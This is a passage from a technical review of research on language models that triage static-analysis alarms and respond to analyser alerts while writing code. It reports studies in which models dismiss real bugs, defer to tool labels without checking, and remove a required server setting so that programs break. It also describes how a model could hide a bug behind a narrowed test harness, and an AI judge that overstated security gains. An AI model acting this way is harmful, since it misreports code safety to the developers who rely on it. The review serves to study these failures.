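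Agrawal and Ahi (2025), in *LLM-Driven SAST-Genius*, make the stronger claim, with less support, that their system uncovers complex vulnerabilities that traditional analysers miss. The system combines Semgrep with a specially trained version of Meta's Llama 3 8B. They base this claim on a test of 25 open-source projects with 170 known vulnerabilities, in which Semgrep found 125 and the combined system found all 170.

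However, they did not test their own model without Semgrep's output. They tested GPT-4 alone, which found 131 of the vulnerabilities, but because GPT-4 is a different model, the comparison cannot show what Semgrep's report contributed.

It is also hard to see how the system would find unflagged defects, because the model begins its analysis when Semgrep flags a possible vulnerability. Semgrep had flagged something in both of the detailed examples of new discoveries. In one, it flagged a file path that a user could control, but could not trace it into another file to see whether the code was exploitable. In the other, it flagged an encoded string as a possible secret, and the model worked out that the program used the string as a key for an outside service.

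In both examples, the model resolved an uncertain alarm, which is useful, but it is triage. If the whole system works this way, Semgrep must have raised some kind of alarm about each of the 45 vulnerabilities the study counts as missed, and the model never had to search unflagged code.

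## When a model sorts a tool's alarms, does it judge them?

In several studies of triage, models given enough of the surrounding code dismissed more than 90% of the false alarms. A model that repeated the tool would have upheld every alarm. These results are the strongest evidence that models can do more than repeat a report, and they fit the finding that most models check planted false alarms.

A high dismissal rate does not by itself show judgement, though. Most alarms are false, so a model that dismissed all of them without reading any code would usually be right. Liu and Gao point out that evaluations of these systems measure the end result and do not isolate how the model treats correct and incorrect evidence. As with acceptance rates, the important measure is the gap between the share of false alarms that a model dismisses and the share of real defects that it dismisses.

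### From an alarm to a verdict

In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang give an example from the OWASP Benchmark, a public collection of small Java programs for testing security tools. In simplified form, the code is:

```
1  param = text sent by the user
2  map["keyA"] = "a_Value"
3  map["keyB"] = param
4  bar = map["keyA"]
5  run the system command "echo " + bar
```

A triage system starts with the alarm. Here CodeQL reports that the command depends on a value from the user. The value appears to flow from line 1 into the map, then out to line 5.

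Next, the system gathers code. The simplest systems put the flagged file into the prompt. Others add functions that call the flagged code or are called by it. Agents search the project themselves.

The model then follows the value along the route and looks for anything that breaks the route, such as a check, a fixed value or a branch that never runs. In this program the route breaks at line 4, which reads `keyA`, but the user's text is stored under `keyB`. The model should call the alarm false and cite that line. The system can then hide the alarm or show the verdict to a developer.

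If line 4 read `keyB` instead, the same alarm would be real. A model that judges alarms should give different verdicts on the two versions.

### Private code at Tencent

Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, tested how well language models triage 433 alarms from the advertising software of the Chinese technology company Tencent. Tencent's own analyser had raised the alarms for possible null-pointer errors, out-of-bounds array accesses and divisions by zero. Developers and a second group of reviewers had examined the alarms as part of their normal work and found 328 false and 105 real. The code is private, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

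The researchers compared several ways of asking. A basic prompt simply asked for a verdict. A system called LLM4SA added the code around the flagged line, including callers and called functions, which could run to hundreds of lines. Another, LLM4PFA, used static analysis to extract the conditions under which the program could follow the reported path, and had the model work out whether that path was possible. The table gives the share of false alarms dismissed, followed by the share of real bugs dismissed:

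| Model | Basic prompt | LLM4SA | LLM4PFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45% / 34% | 84% / 16% | 98% / 25% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26% / 17% | 89% / 28% | 94% / 12% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 52% / 38% | 96% / 35% | 98% / 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29% / 16% | 92% / 14% | 95% / 14% |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4o rejected many of the tool's claims but could barely tell true ones from false ones. The four models' balanced accuracy was only about 0.55 to 0.57. With LLM4PFA it was 0.87 to 0.91, so the same models judged the claims much better when they had the right evidence. Some of the improvement came from the static analysis that extracted the conditions. Several of the researchers had also developed LLM4PFA.

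The alarms may have been easier than usual. Du and colleagues left out alarms with missing code or an unsettled verdict, and they note that most of the rest involved only short pieces of code. The methods did worse on long functions and on code with many nested conditions.

Reviewers at Tencent spend 10 to 20 minutes on each alarm. With Claude Opus 4, LLM4PFA dismissed about 308 false alarms, which would save roughly 50 to 100 hours. It also dismissed about 13 real bugs, or 12% of all the real ones. These bugs made up only 4% of the dismissed alarms, mainly because there were so many false alarms to dismiss. Du and colleagues say companies expect a filter to keep at least 90% of real bugs, and LLM4PFA fell short of that with every model. They suggest using it to replace one round of manual review, not all of it.

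### Agents that open other files

Xiong and Zhang tested three agents, each with three models. They asked the agents to check whether a finding was a real vulnerability or a false positive, without saying how common false positives were. Four static analysers had between them flagged 1,303 of the 1,325 harmless programs in the OWASP Benchmark. The best combination, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, dismissed about 94% of these false alarms. The same model dismissed about 77% when it received the flagged file in a single prompt.

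The researchers read 256 runs in which the agent had correctly dismissed an alarm that the single prompt had upheld. In about half of them, the agent opened at least one file other than the test program, and in a quarter, it cited evidence from such a file in its verdict. In one case, a file name seemed to come from the user, but the agent opened a helper class and found that it always returned the same word. In another, the unsafe branch ran only if (7 × 18) + 106 was 200 or less. The agent calculated that the sum is 232, so the branch never runs.

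A smaller experiment tested how much the verdicts depended on such evidence. It used 50 CodeQL alarms, 22 false and 28 real, from five C and C++ projects. The repairs that the researchers used to select the code came at least ten months after Claude Sonnet 4's training data ended. They then took away some of the agent's abilities:

| What the model could use | False alarms dismissed, of 22 | Real defects dismissed, of 28 |
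|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 21 | 1 |
| Agent that could not follow code into other files | 10 | 0 |
| Agent limited to a single turn | 9 | 1 |
| Single prompt with the flagged file | 8 | 1 |
| Single prompt with every file the full agent had opened | 8 | 1 |

Without access to other files, the agent lost 26 correct verdicts, all of which became "unknown". A model that dismissed alarms by habit would have kept dismissing them. This is the most direct evidence from triage that a model's verdicts depended on what it found in the code.

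However, many of these alarms were easy to check. At least 12 of the 22 false ones concerned variables that CodeQL had wrongly reported as unused, and searching for a variable's name can show whether it is used. Supplying all the files at once did not help, so the gain seems to have come from searching and reading in steps.

Extra steps did not help every model. Xiong and Zhang found 145 benchmark cases in which DeepSeek's chat model correctly rejected a false alarm when given a single prompt but upheld it when run in SWE-agent. The agent often cited some other possible fault, such as an error message that revealed too much, because it had started looking for anything wrong with the program instead of judging the alarm.

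### Dismissing real defects

The agent that dismissed 94% of the benchmark's false alarms also dismissed 314 of 1,411 real defects, or 22%. The rate varied enormously with the type of defect:

| Type of defect | Real defects dismissed |
|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 0.4% |
| SQL injection | 1.1% |
| Command injection | 2.4% |
| Missing secure setting on a cookie | 50.0% |
| Mixing trusted and untrusted data | 77.1% |
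| Weak cryptography | 77.2% |
| Weak hashing | 84.5% |

The last four types account for 289 of the 314 wrongly dismissed defects. For command injection, the agent dismissed 98% of the false alarms and 2% of the real ones, which is hard to explain unless it was judging them. In these cases, the model can follow a route through the code and check whether it is broken. Deciding whether an algorithm is too weak, however, requires knowledge from outside the program. The agent sometimes dismissed alarms about weak algorithms as advice about good practice, or assumed protections that did not exist.

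A comparison on real Java projects shows how a headline figure can hide this problem. Xiong and Zhang sampled 50 CodeQL alarms, 31 of them false. One researcher decided 48 of the labels. The table gives the results for the agent OpenHands:

| Model | False alarms dismissed | Real defects dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |

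GPT-5 dismissed 93% of the false alarms, the highest share in the comparison, but also two thirds of the real defects. It still scored slightly higher than Claude here (80.0 against 77.8) on the researchers' F1 score, which measures how well a model identifies false alarms. A team that wanted to keep its real defects would not prefer GPT-5.

However, GPT-5's dismissal rate depended heavily on the type of alarm. On the OWASP Benchmark, with a single prompt, it dismissed only 1.7% of the false alarms about weak cryptography.

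Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques*, report much lower losses. They tested several models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, on three suites of test programs. Their system ran the model several times on each alarm and checked whether the verdicts agreed. For one suite, it also had the model evaluate the reasoning from each run and choose a verdict. With these measures, three mid-sized reasoning models dismissed at least 94.8% of the false alarms on every suite and at most 2% of the real bugs. Bugs that the system flagged for repair or for a person's attention did not count as dismissed.

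Test programs may be easier than production code, and models may remember them. Klieber and colleagues removed identifying details from Juliet, a widely used public test suite, but o4-mini could often still identify the test it was reading. They therefore base their broader claims mainly on another suite, FormAI, for which they had made their own unpublished labels. They also tested the model on Juliet with flipped verdicts. The results suggested that it was reasoning about the code rather than reciting answers, though they say this does not rule out overfitting. In a few cases, the model's explanation convinced them that their own label was wrong.

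Agreement between runs can expose guesses, but not a mistake that a model makes every time, like the false SQL injection in Snyk's test.

### Would a model dismiss alarms by habit?

On the Tencent alarms, Du and colleagues also tried LineVul, an older program that learned to detect vulnerabilities from labelled code. It called every alarm false, so its accuracy was 76%, the share of alarms that were false. That was higher than the accuracy of any of the four language models when they were given the basic prompt, but LineVul's balanced accuracy was 0.5.

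A language model could do something similar if the prompt told it that most alarms are false. Using that information is not a mistake in itself. By Bayes' rule:

odds that an alarm is real = odds before reading the code × strength of the evidence in the code

Suppose the code is five times as likely to look the way it does if the alarm is real than if it is false. If half of all alarms are real, the odds are 5 to 1 that this one is real, and the model should uphold it. If only one in ten is real, the odds are 1/9 × 5, or 5 to 9, so the model should dismiss the alarm even though it reads the code the same way. Even a careful model would therefore dismiss more real defects if told that most alarms are false, at least when the evidence is unclear and it treats dismissing a real defect as no worse than upholding a false alarm, and vice versa.

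The stated rate of false alarms should make almost no difference when the code shows whether an alarm is real. In the map example, line 4 shows that the user's text never reaches the command, whether 10% or 90% of alarms are false. If line 4 read `keyB`, the alarm would be real at either rate. A researcher could give a model the same alarms with different stated rates and compare its verdicts on clear and unclear cases. If a higher stated rate led the model to dismiss alarms that the code clearly shows are real, the model would be following the rate and not the evidence. No published study of static-analysis alarms appears to have done this, or to have varied the actual share of false alarms while keeping everything else the same.

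The test has practical value because developers may soon supply such rates. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) recommends that toolmakers publish the false-alarm rate of each rule, so that users can switch off rules that are often wrong. A model could use those figures to decide which alarms to check more closely, or as a reason to skip checking.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) examined a related task, in which agents handle alerts about possible attacks on an organisation's systems. The rate at which agents dismissed harmless alerts differed by at most 2.8 percentage points between those that had retrieved records and those that had not. For real attacks, retrieval was strongly associated with whether the agent wrongly dismissed the alert. An agent that dismisses alerts without investigating can therefore seem effective when most alerts are harmless. These agents investigated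 events, not code, so the result shows only that this problem can occur in triage.

### What it takes to rule out a bug

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, argue that a plausible explanation does not justify dismissing an alarm. A model can confirm a bug by finding one way of running the program that triggers it, but to dismiss the alarm it must rule out every such way. An explanation in prose can sound complete and still miss a run that triggers the bug.

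Their example comes from an Android audio driver. In simplified form:

```
items has room for 16 numbers, at positions 0 to 15
if value > 16: stop
n = value
for i from 1 to n - 1: write to items[i]
```

The loop can write outside the array despite the check, because `value` is a 64-bit number that the user controls and `n` has only 32 bits. The value −4,294,967,279 passes the check because it is negative. When the program copies it into `n`, the upper bits disappear and `n` becomes 17. The loop then writes to `items[16]`, just past the end of the array. An earlier filter based on a language model had missed this bug, and so had a manual review.

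Li and colleagues built a system, Evident, that dismisses an alarm only if an established static analyser, Frama-C/Eva, rules out the error, so the final decision does not rest with the model. The model writes a harness, a small program that sets up what the driver needs and then calls it, and Eva analyses this harness. Eva's analysis covers every value that an input could have. It may report errors that cannot happen, but it is designed never to miss one that can. Running Eva precisely on the whole Linux kernel would take too long, so the model has to isolate the relevant part.

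The model could still hide a bug by writing a bad harness. If the harness assumed that users send only values from 0 to 16, Eva would correctly find no error in it, but the driver would still have the bug. Evident therefore requires numeric inputs to cover the full range of their type. It also checks that the harness does not narrow them before calling the driver, that Eva reaches the flagged operation, and that the harness does not skip part of the reported route. If a check fails, the model can try to repair the harness. If the repair fails, the alarm stays on the list.

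The researchers tested Evident on 200 alarms from Android drivers, 160 false and 40 real. They compared it with BugLens, an earlier system by some of the same researchers that prompts a model to work through structured reasoning steps, and with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which could search the entire kernel. In both of these, the model decides. All the systems in this table used GPT-5.5:

| System | False alarms dismissed, of 160 | Real bugs dismissed, of 40 | Accuracy |
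|---|---|---|---|
| BugLens | 127 (79%) | 14 (35%) | 76.5% |
| Codex | 124 (78%) | 18 (45%) | 73.0% |
| Codex, told to avoid missing bugs | 123 (77%) | 11 (28%) | 76.0% |
| Evident | 102 (64%) | 0 | 71.0% |

Evident left more false alarms for people to read but dismissed no real bugs. It had the lowest accuracy because accuracy counts keeping a false alarm and dismissing a real bug as equal mistakes, and there were four times as many false alarms as real bugs. Results were similar with three other models, which dismissed between 78 and 98 false alarms and no real bugs when using Evident, but dismissed between 4 and 17 real bugs when using BugLens.

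When told to avoid missing bugs, Codex dismissed seven fewer real bugs and kept only one more false alarm. If it had just become more reluctant to dismiss all alarms, it should have kept many more false ones. It seems to have had some idea which dismissals were doubtful, although seven bugs is a small sample. The four alarms it left undecided under this instruction were all real.

Evident could still dismiss a real bug despite its perfect score. It missed none of the 40 bugs, but the 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate extends to about 9%. All but one of the bugs came from a single detector. Li and colleagues developed the harness checks on the same 200 alarms, although with a different model. The checks cover only certain errors.

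The restrictions mattered, however. When GPT-5.5 could choose the input values and no checks followed, the system dismissed 116 false alarms but also nine real bugs. In another variant, GPT-5.5 saw Eva's results on the checked harnesses and made the final decision itself. It dismissed four real bugs that Eva had flagged, so it was not simply repeating the analyser. In three cases it reasoned incorrectly about how C handles integers, and in the fourth it decided that the operation looked safe.

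*VulnSAGE* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a larger role but checks the facts it relies on. For example, an analyser may warn that a program uses part of an object before giving it a value, and the model may answer that a helper function sets that value. Program analysis then checks whether the helper received the same object, since an explanation about a different object can sound just as convincing. The system counts the model's interpretation only if every program relation it cites is present.

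VulnSAGE dismissed 89 of 97 false alarms and kept 85 of 90 real defects. Without its checks on the program's structure, it upheld 14 false alarms in one set instead of four, and missed three real defects in another instead of one. The checks don't cover the model's interpretation of what the code does, so they offer weaker protection than a full analysis of the reported error.

### Programs that trigger the flaw

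An alarm is easier to prove real than false, because a single failing run is enough to show that it is real. Klieber and colleagues had the model write a program that triggers the reported flaw. For the payout function, that program could act as a recipient and collect the payout twice.

The test program has to trigger the reported flaw in the code under examination, not a fault in the test program itself, so the researchers added a validity check. The check rejected every program that the model had written for a false alarm. A valid trigger was therefore strong evidence that the flaw was real, and this evidence came from running the code rather than from asking a model for a second opinion.

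The lack of a trigger is much weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues also tried to reproduce the defects that VulnSAGE had upheld and succeeded for 25, although 85 of the defects it kept were real. A team that dismissed every alarm without a working trigger would have missed at least 60 real defects.

Triggers are more useful for deciding which alarms to look at first. Chen and colleagues applied VulnSAGE to 45,440 alarms from five analysers on 200 popular C and C++ projects, and reproduced 104 defects. The projects' maintainers had responded to 26 of these and confirmed 24, including ten that nobody had reported before.

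## Does a model writing code follow a warning that is wrong for the task?

A model that receives an alarm while writing a program has to decide what to do about the flagged line, and the simplest response is to remove it. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the task requires that line. In 83 cases, a working server program had to accept connections from other machines, but an analyser rule flagged the setting that allows this. The models removed the setting in 79 of those cases, although the prompt included an instruction to give the task priority. The researchers call this overcompliance. But on other tasks, alerts helped one of the three models write more programs that were both working and secure.

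### Stopping the model mid-program

The three models were DeepSeek-V4.1-flash and two older models from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and the larger Qwen2.5-72B. Earlier systems let a model finish its program and then asked for repairs. Lunghi and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of the alert itself, so they gave it to the model during writing. Their main method, Steering, works like this:

1. Each time the model completes a line, a control program runs Semgrep on the code so far, as long as the code is valid Python.
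2. If Semgrep raises an alert, the control program stops the model and deletes the flagged line and everything after it.
3. The control program adds the alert to the end of the user's message, together with a recommendation for that rule. GPT-5.2 had written the recommendations before the experiment. The prompt says to follow them only if they do not conflict with the task.
4. The model continues from the remaining code. If the same alert returns, the control program deletes the whole program and the model starts again.

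After five deletions, or when a round would repeat an earlier one, the model finishes the program with Semgrep switched off. A model can therefore keep a flagged line only by writing it again after the control program deletes it. The results show how the models responded to repeated deletions, and they may respond differently to a single alert.

A second method, called Comment, inserts the analyser's message into the code as a note beginning "I will avoid this issue", but gives no recommendation. The researchers compared both methods with letting the model write code unguided and with several existing systems. One of these, FDSP, gives the model an analyser's report on the finished program and has it try several repairs. Another, Self-Refine, has the model criticise and rewrite its own program without an analyser.

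### Judging security without the guiding analyser

If Semgrep both guided the models and graded their programs, a model could improve its score just by avoiding the patterns that Semgrep recognises. Lunghi and colleagues therefore measured security in other ways, on three sets of Python tasks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Relation between alerts and tasks | Measure of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiskyPy | 73 | Typical solutions trigger alerts | A language model's judgement |
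| SecEvalPlus | 140 | Alerts are rare | Security tests |
| BaxBench | 84 | The most common alert conflicts with the task | Attacks on the running program |

*RiskyPy* (Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) is the most favourable setting for an analyser, because it includes only tasks that a small model could solve and for which Bandit or Semgrep flagged a stronger model's solution. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) is at the other extreme. It uses attacks written by experts because static analysers make too many mistakes.

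The RiskyPy measure is the weakest of the three. To check the judge, GPT-5.1, two software engineers labelled 50 programs as secure or insecure. They agreed on only 33, and the judge gave the same label on 28 of those. On the other 17, it agreed with each engineer about equally often. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, found that when GPT-5.2 judged security from source code, its verdicts matched known test results only 61% of the time. That was a different model on different tasks, but small differences on RiskyPy still deserve little weight.

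### A server that has to accept outside connections

Each BaxBench prompt asks for a web server that listens on 0.0.0.0, meaning all of the machine's network addresses. The program runs in a container, an isolated environment, and the tests connect from outside. One Semgrep rule flags this setting in programs that use Flask, a Python framework for web applications, and warns that it could expose the server publicly. That warning is useful to a developer trying out an unfinished program on a laptop, but the server in this task is meant to be reached from outside.

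In simplified form, the required line and a typical replacement are:

```
required:         app.run(host="0.0.0.0", port=5000)
after the alert:  app.run(host="127.0.0.1", port=5000)
```

The replacement accepts connections only from inside the container, so the tests cannot reach the server. Unlike the false alarms in Liu and Gao's experiments, the alert is accurate about the code, but it is wrong for the task described in the same prompt.

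Of the 83 programs that had worked without guidance and triggered this rule, only four kept the setting under Steering, and all four came from the same model. The 83 programs come from at most 28 Flask tasks, because BaxBench has 28 applications for each framework. Three models attempted these tasks, and two of them ran every task three times, so many of the programs are repeated attempts at the same task. The result is therefore strong evidence about this one rule but much weaker evidence about conflicting alerts in general.

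The study's table of outcomes lists only 38 programs as broken by this rule. It puts a program under "did nothing" if the unguided version was already secure, even if the edit then broke it. The other 41 removals must be in this category. Many of those programs seem to have stopped working as well, since Steering reduced the number of working BaxBench programs across the three models from 245 to 182.

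The results for DeepSeek show how misleading some measures of security can be:

| DeepSeek on BaxBench | No guidance | Steering | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by Semgrep | 34.1% | 3.6% | 35.3% |
| Successfully attacked | 32.1% | 22.2% | 35.3% |
| Working | 65.9% | 48.0% | 68.3% |
| Working and secure | 38.9% | 28.6% | 38.9% |

With Steering, the share of programs that were both working and secure fell significantly, by about ten percentage points. Among the programs that still worked, 40% were insecure with Steering, compared with 41% without it. Steering does seem to have made the programs safer when judged by alerts or successful attacks, but an attack also fails when it cannot reach the server.

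The Comment column suggests that DeepSeek's overcompliance depended on how it received the alert. When the alert was in a code comment, DeepSeek kept the flagged setting about as often as it did without guidance, and its programs worked just as well. Steering adds a recommended fix and puts the alert in the user's message, which normally contains instructions. Either change could have made DeepSeek more likely to comply, and the study does not separate their effects. FDSP did even more damage than Steering, rewriting the address so often that only 2.4% of DeepSeek's programs worked and none of the Qwen models' did.

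DeepSeek did not follow every alert under Steering, either. Another rule flags requests to web addresses that the program receives or builds while running. Many RiskyPy tasks call for such requests. DeepSeek kept the flagged behaviour in 53% of 73 cases, so it could decline an alert but did not do so reliably.

### Which alerts helped

On RiskyPy, where alerts fit the tasks better, DeepSeek benefited from Steering:

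| DeepSeek on RiskyPy | Working | Judged secure | Both | Output, relative to no guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 96.3% | 54.3% | 52.5% | 1.0 |
| Comment | 81.3% | 60.3% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
| Steering | 82.2% | 77.6% | 64.4% | 1.7 |
| Self-Refine, no analyser | 89.5% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 18.3 |
| FDSP | 77.6% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 9.8 |

Steering raised the share of programs that were both working and secure by about 12 percentage points. Self-Refine raised it by 11 without any analyser, so the model could find many of the improvements itself when asked to review its code. Steering's clearest advantage was that the model wrote less than a tenth as much text. It saved less time, because Semgrep had to run after every line. Steering took 9.6 times as long as unguided writing, Self-Refine 18 times and FDSP 8 times.

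Steering did not improve either Qwen model. The share of programs that both worked and were secure fell from 31.5% to 28.8% for the smaller model and from 34.7% to 30.6% for the larger one, though neither change was significant. Both models produced more programs that the judge rated secure, but they broke too many others for the combined share to rise.

The results for individual rules help explain why. Each figure in the table below is the percentage of cases that Steering solved minus the percentage it broke, with the number of cases in brackets. A case counts as solved if a working but insecure program became secure and still worked.

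| Flagged code | Change needed | DeepSeek | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard XML parser | Substitute a hardened parser | +28 (99) | +3 (99) | −6 (33) |
| `eval`, which runs text as code | Restructure the program | +64 (33) | −33 (63) | −32 (19) |
| `pickle`, which loads stored objects | Restructure the program | +42 (12) | −21 (14) | −50 (6) |
| Command run through a shell | Restructure the command | −2 (45) | −4 (48) | −28 (18) |
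| Server on all addresses | None, the task requires it | −23 (78) | −16 (82) | −26 (27) |

Following the XML rule requires only a local change, because the hardened parser can replace the standard one. It was the only rule with a positive result for more than one model.

Replacing `eval` is harder. In a calculator program from BaxBench, Qwen2.5-72B passed the user's arithmetic expression straight to `eval`, so an attacker could send a system command instead. A secure version has to parse the expression and allow only arithmetic, which takes dozens of extra lines. Qwen2.5-72B wrote such a version when Vero and colleagues named the likely vulnerabilities in the prompt, but under Steering it solved only 2 of its 63 `eval` cases and broke 23. DeepSeek solved 21 of 33 and broke none.

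Model size alone does not explain this difference, since the larger Qwen model did about as badly on `eval` as the smaller one. A rule's Semgrep severity rating did not predict the result either. But these comparisons rest on few independent examples. Only 11 of Semgrep's 225 rules interrupted a model, and DeepSeek's 33 `eval` cases pool three runs, so they may come from as few as 11 tasks.

### The gap between alert-free and secure code

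Lunghi and colleagues compared two measures of success on RiskyPy across three models and four methods that use an analyser: Steering, Comment, and FDSP with either Bandit or Semgrep. The share of programs that worked and had no alerts rose significantly in all 12 combinations of model and method, by between 12 and 48 percentage points. The share that worked and were judged secure rose significantly in only two, both with DeepSeek.

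FDSP with Semgrep improved DeepSeek's result by 9 points, and a larger experiment might have confirmed this as one more gain. In the other nine comparisons, the change ranged from a loss of 7 points to a gain of half a point. With Steering, for instance, Qwen2.5-72B's share of working, alert-free programs rose from 19% to 44%, but its share of working and secure programs fell slightly.

Part of the gap arises because many flagged programs were already secure. Without guidance, the judge considered 39% to 52% of the flagged working programs secure. Rewriting one of these can remove the alert, but it fixes no vulnerability and may break the program. In 9% to 12% of RiskyPy cases, Steering cleared the alert and left a working program that was still insecure. The original flaw may have survived in a form that the rule does not recognise, or the program may have had a different flaw all along.

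The analysers also miss most defects when a benchmark is not built around their rules. On SecEvalPlus, between 62% and 87% of the working programs failed a security test. Semgrep and Bandit together flagged at most 5.6% of these insecure programs, so a model that repaired every flagged program would still have left more than 94% of them insecure. The tools cause this limit, so it would remain even if their reports never made a model search less carefully elsewhere.

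Other comparisons with independent checks show similar problems:

- Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, reviewed 1,080 programs written by models and found 61% of them secure. Semgrep's overall figure was almost the same, at 60%, but its verdicts on individual programs matched the human labels only 65% of the time. CodeQL's matched 61% of the time, no better than calling every program secure.
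- On code from GitHub Copilot, CodeQL found the weakness under test in 18% of samples, while manual inspection found it in 74%, according to *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026).
- Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, tested three earlier methods for making generated code safer. Static analysers overstated their security by a factor of 7 to 21, and 37% to 60% of the outputs that counted as secure did not work.

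A second analyser is not necessarily an independent check. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues had two small models repair their own programs in response to Bandit's alerts. The share of working programs roughly halved, from 57% to 30% for one model and from 72% to 38% for the other. Semgrep also flagged fewer of the repaired programs, which the researchers took as confirmation that security had improved. But Lunghi and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, point out that Bandit and Semgrep have rules for the same common patterns, so changes that remove one tool's alerts will often remove the other's.

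Analyser feedback can still produce real gains. Le and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini repair its programs over five rounds with feedback from CodeQL. The share of secure programs rose by 5.0 percentage points by CodeQL's own verdicts, and the share of working and secure programs rose by 6.7 points in hidden tests, so here the analyser did not exaggerate the improvement. When the feedback came from a language model that read the source code, that model reported a gain of 16 points, but the hidden tests showed none.

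A repair loop doesn't have to break programs, either. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review, describes a loop that gives the model alerts from Bandit and a second analyser but rejects any revision that fails a test. Over ten rounds, the share of programs that Bandit flagged fell from 45% to 13%, while the share that passed their tests rose from 37% to 47%. Such tests would catch the change to the server address if they connected from outside the container. However, the drop in Bandit's alerts may overstate the improvement in security, because Bandit also guided the repairs.

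### Acting on an alarm and judging one

These results seem to contradict Liu and Gao's auditing experiments. Both studies tested DeepSeek's v4.1-flash. As an auditor, it rejected most false alarms, but under Steering it removed the required server setting in nearly every case.

The model's task may explain some of the difference. An auditor has to decide whether the code is vulnerable, which includes checking the alarm against the code. Under Steering, the model receives the alarm as a correction, after the control program has deleted the line, in a message with a recommended replacement. The model can then continue without considering whether the alarm applies.

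No experiment has tested this explanation, and the two studies differ in other ways that could matter. Liu and Gao's models could disprove a false alarm by finding a check in the function. In BaxBench, nothing in the code showed that the alarm was wrong, so the model had to compare it with a requirement elsewhere in the prompt. Restricting access to a server may also look like a harmless precaution.

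Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *CodeCureAgent*, built a system in which an agent must decide whether the analyser's warning is right before it edits anything. If the warning is right, the agent repairs the code; otherwise, it adds a comment that silences the warning. In one case, the analyser SonarQube warned that a function passed two arguments in the wrong order. The agent looked at the surrounding code and saw that the reversal was deliberate, because the function was meant to return the opposite result, so it silenced the warning and left the arguments unchanged.

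One of the researchers checked the agent's verdicts on 291 warnings, each from a different rule. The agent had recognised 81 of the 86 false warnings and wrongly dismissed 19 of the 205 real ones. A model that can edit code can therefore reject many false warnings when it is first asked to judge them. The result does not show that asking for a judgement first made the difference, because most of these warnings concerned code quality rather than security, and the agent used a different model and could search the whole project. A direct test would give one model the same BaxBench alert in two ways, once as in Steering and once with a request to say first whether the task requires the flagged setting.

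## Why does a model accept a claim it could check?

When a model accepts a false claim about line 12 of a function, line 12 is in its prompt. In Liu and Gao's audits, deepseek-chat often accepted false assurances that it could refute when the researchers asked it to judge each claim separately. Inability can therefore explain only part of its deference. Researchers have suggested several other causes, and each leads to a prediction:

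| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| A tool's verdict only shifts the model's leaning | Flags on vulnerable and harmless code rise and fall together, and alarms move verdicts about as much as assurances |
| Tool output outweighs the model's own reading | A claim has more influence as a tool result than as ordinary text |
| Agreeing with the tool seems to complete the task | Models repeat claims even after noticing a problem with them |
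| Training favours agreement | Models accept claims whichever way they point |
| An alarm starts a search and an assurance ends one | Models check alarms more than assurances |

More than one of these may be true, and the evidence for them comes partly from tasks other than auditing.

### A verdict without a reason

The best evidence for a shift in leaning comes from Shahriar and colleagues. They gave eight models 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions from PrimeVul and 435 harmless counterparts. Besides labelling the code "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE", they tried a milder wording, in which the code had passed or not passed the security checks that precede a merge into the project. The table shows how the share of functions flagged changed, in percentage points, when the unfavourable result replaced the favourable one:

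| Model | "VULNERABLE" for "SAFE": vulnerable code | Harmless code | "Did not pass" for "passed": vulnerable code | Harmless code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | +41 | +45 | +20 | +19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +28 | +32 | +10 | +13 |
| Qwen3 Coder | +28 | +24 | +10 | +9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +25 | +20 | +17 | +22 |
| LLaMA 4 | +9 | +9 | +10 | +9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4 | +5 | +8 | +16 |
| GPT 5.2 | −9 | −11 | 0 | −1 |
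| Mistral Small 3 | −9 | −14 | +22 | +22 |

After an unfavourable result, the models flagged more of the harmless functions as well as more of the vulnerable ones. This suggests they were not reading more carefully, which should have increased only the share of vulnerable functions flagged. The same happened when the researchers changed the supposed author of the code or the stated purpose of the review. Across all 48 combinations of model and cue, each extra percentage point of vulnerable functions flagged came with about 0.99 extra points of harmless ones. Liu and Gao report that Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that the text accompanying a code change can bias a model's review.

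The direction of the shift was less consistent. GPT 5.2 flagged fewer functions after a "VULNERABLE" label than with no label, while a "SAFE" label hardly affected it. Mistral went against the explicit label but followed the milder wording. Shahriar and colleagues could not explain these reversals.

A model can reasonably shift its leaning in response to a label. Without one, Qwen3 Coder flagged 39% of the vulnerable functions and 38% of the harmless ones, so it could barely tell them apart. Anyone who could do no better would have good reason to follow an outside verdict from a source they believed to be reliable. The explicit label also changed detection by about 20 points on average for defects that a model can find only by tracking values or program state, compared with 13 for defects with a recognisable pattern, such as a missing release of memory, which fits the idea that labels matter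 most when the model is unsure.

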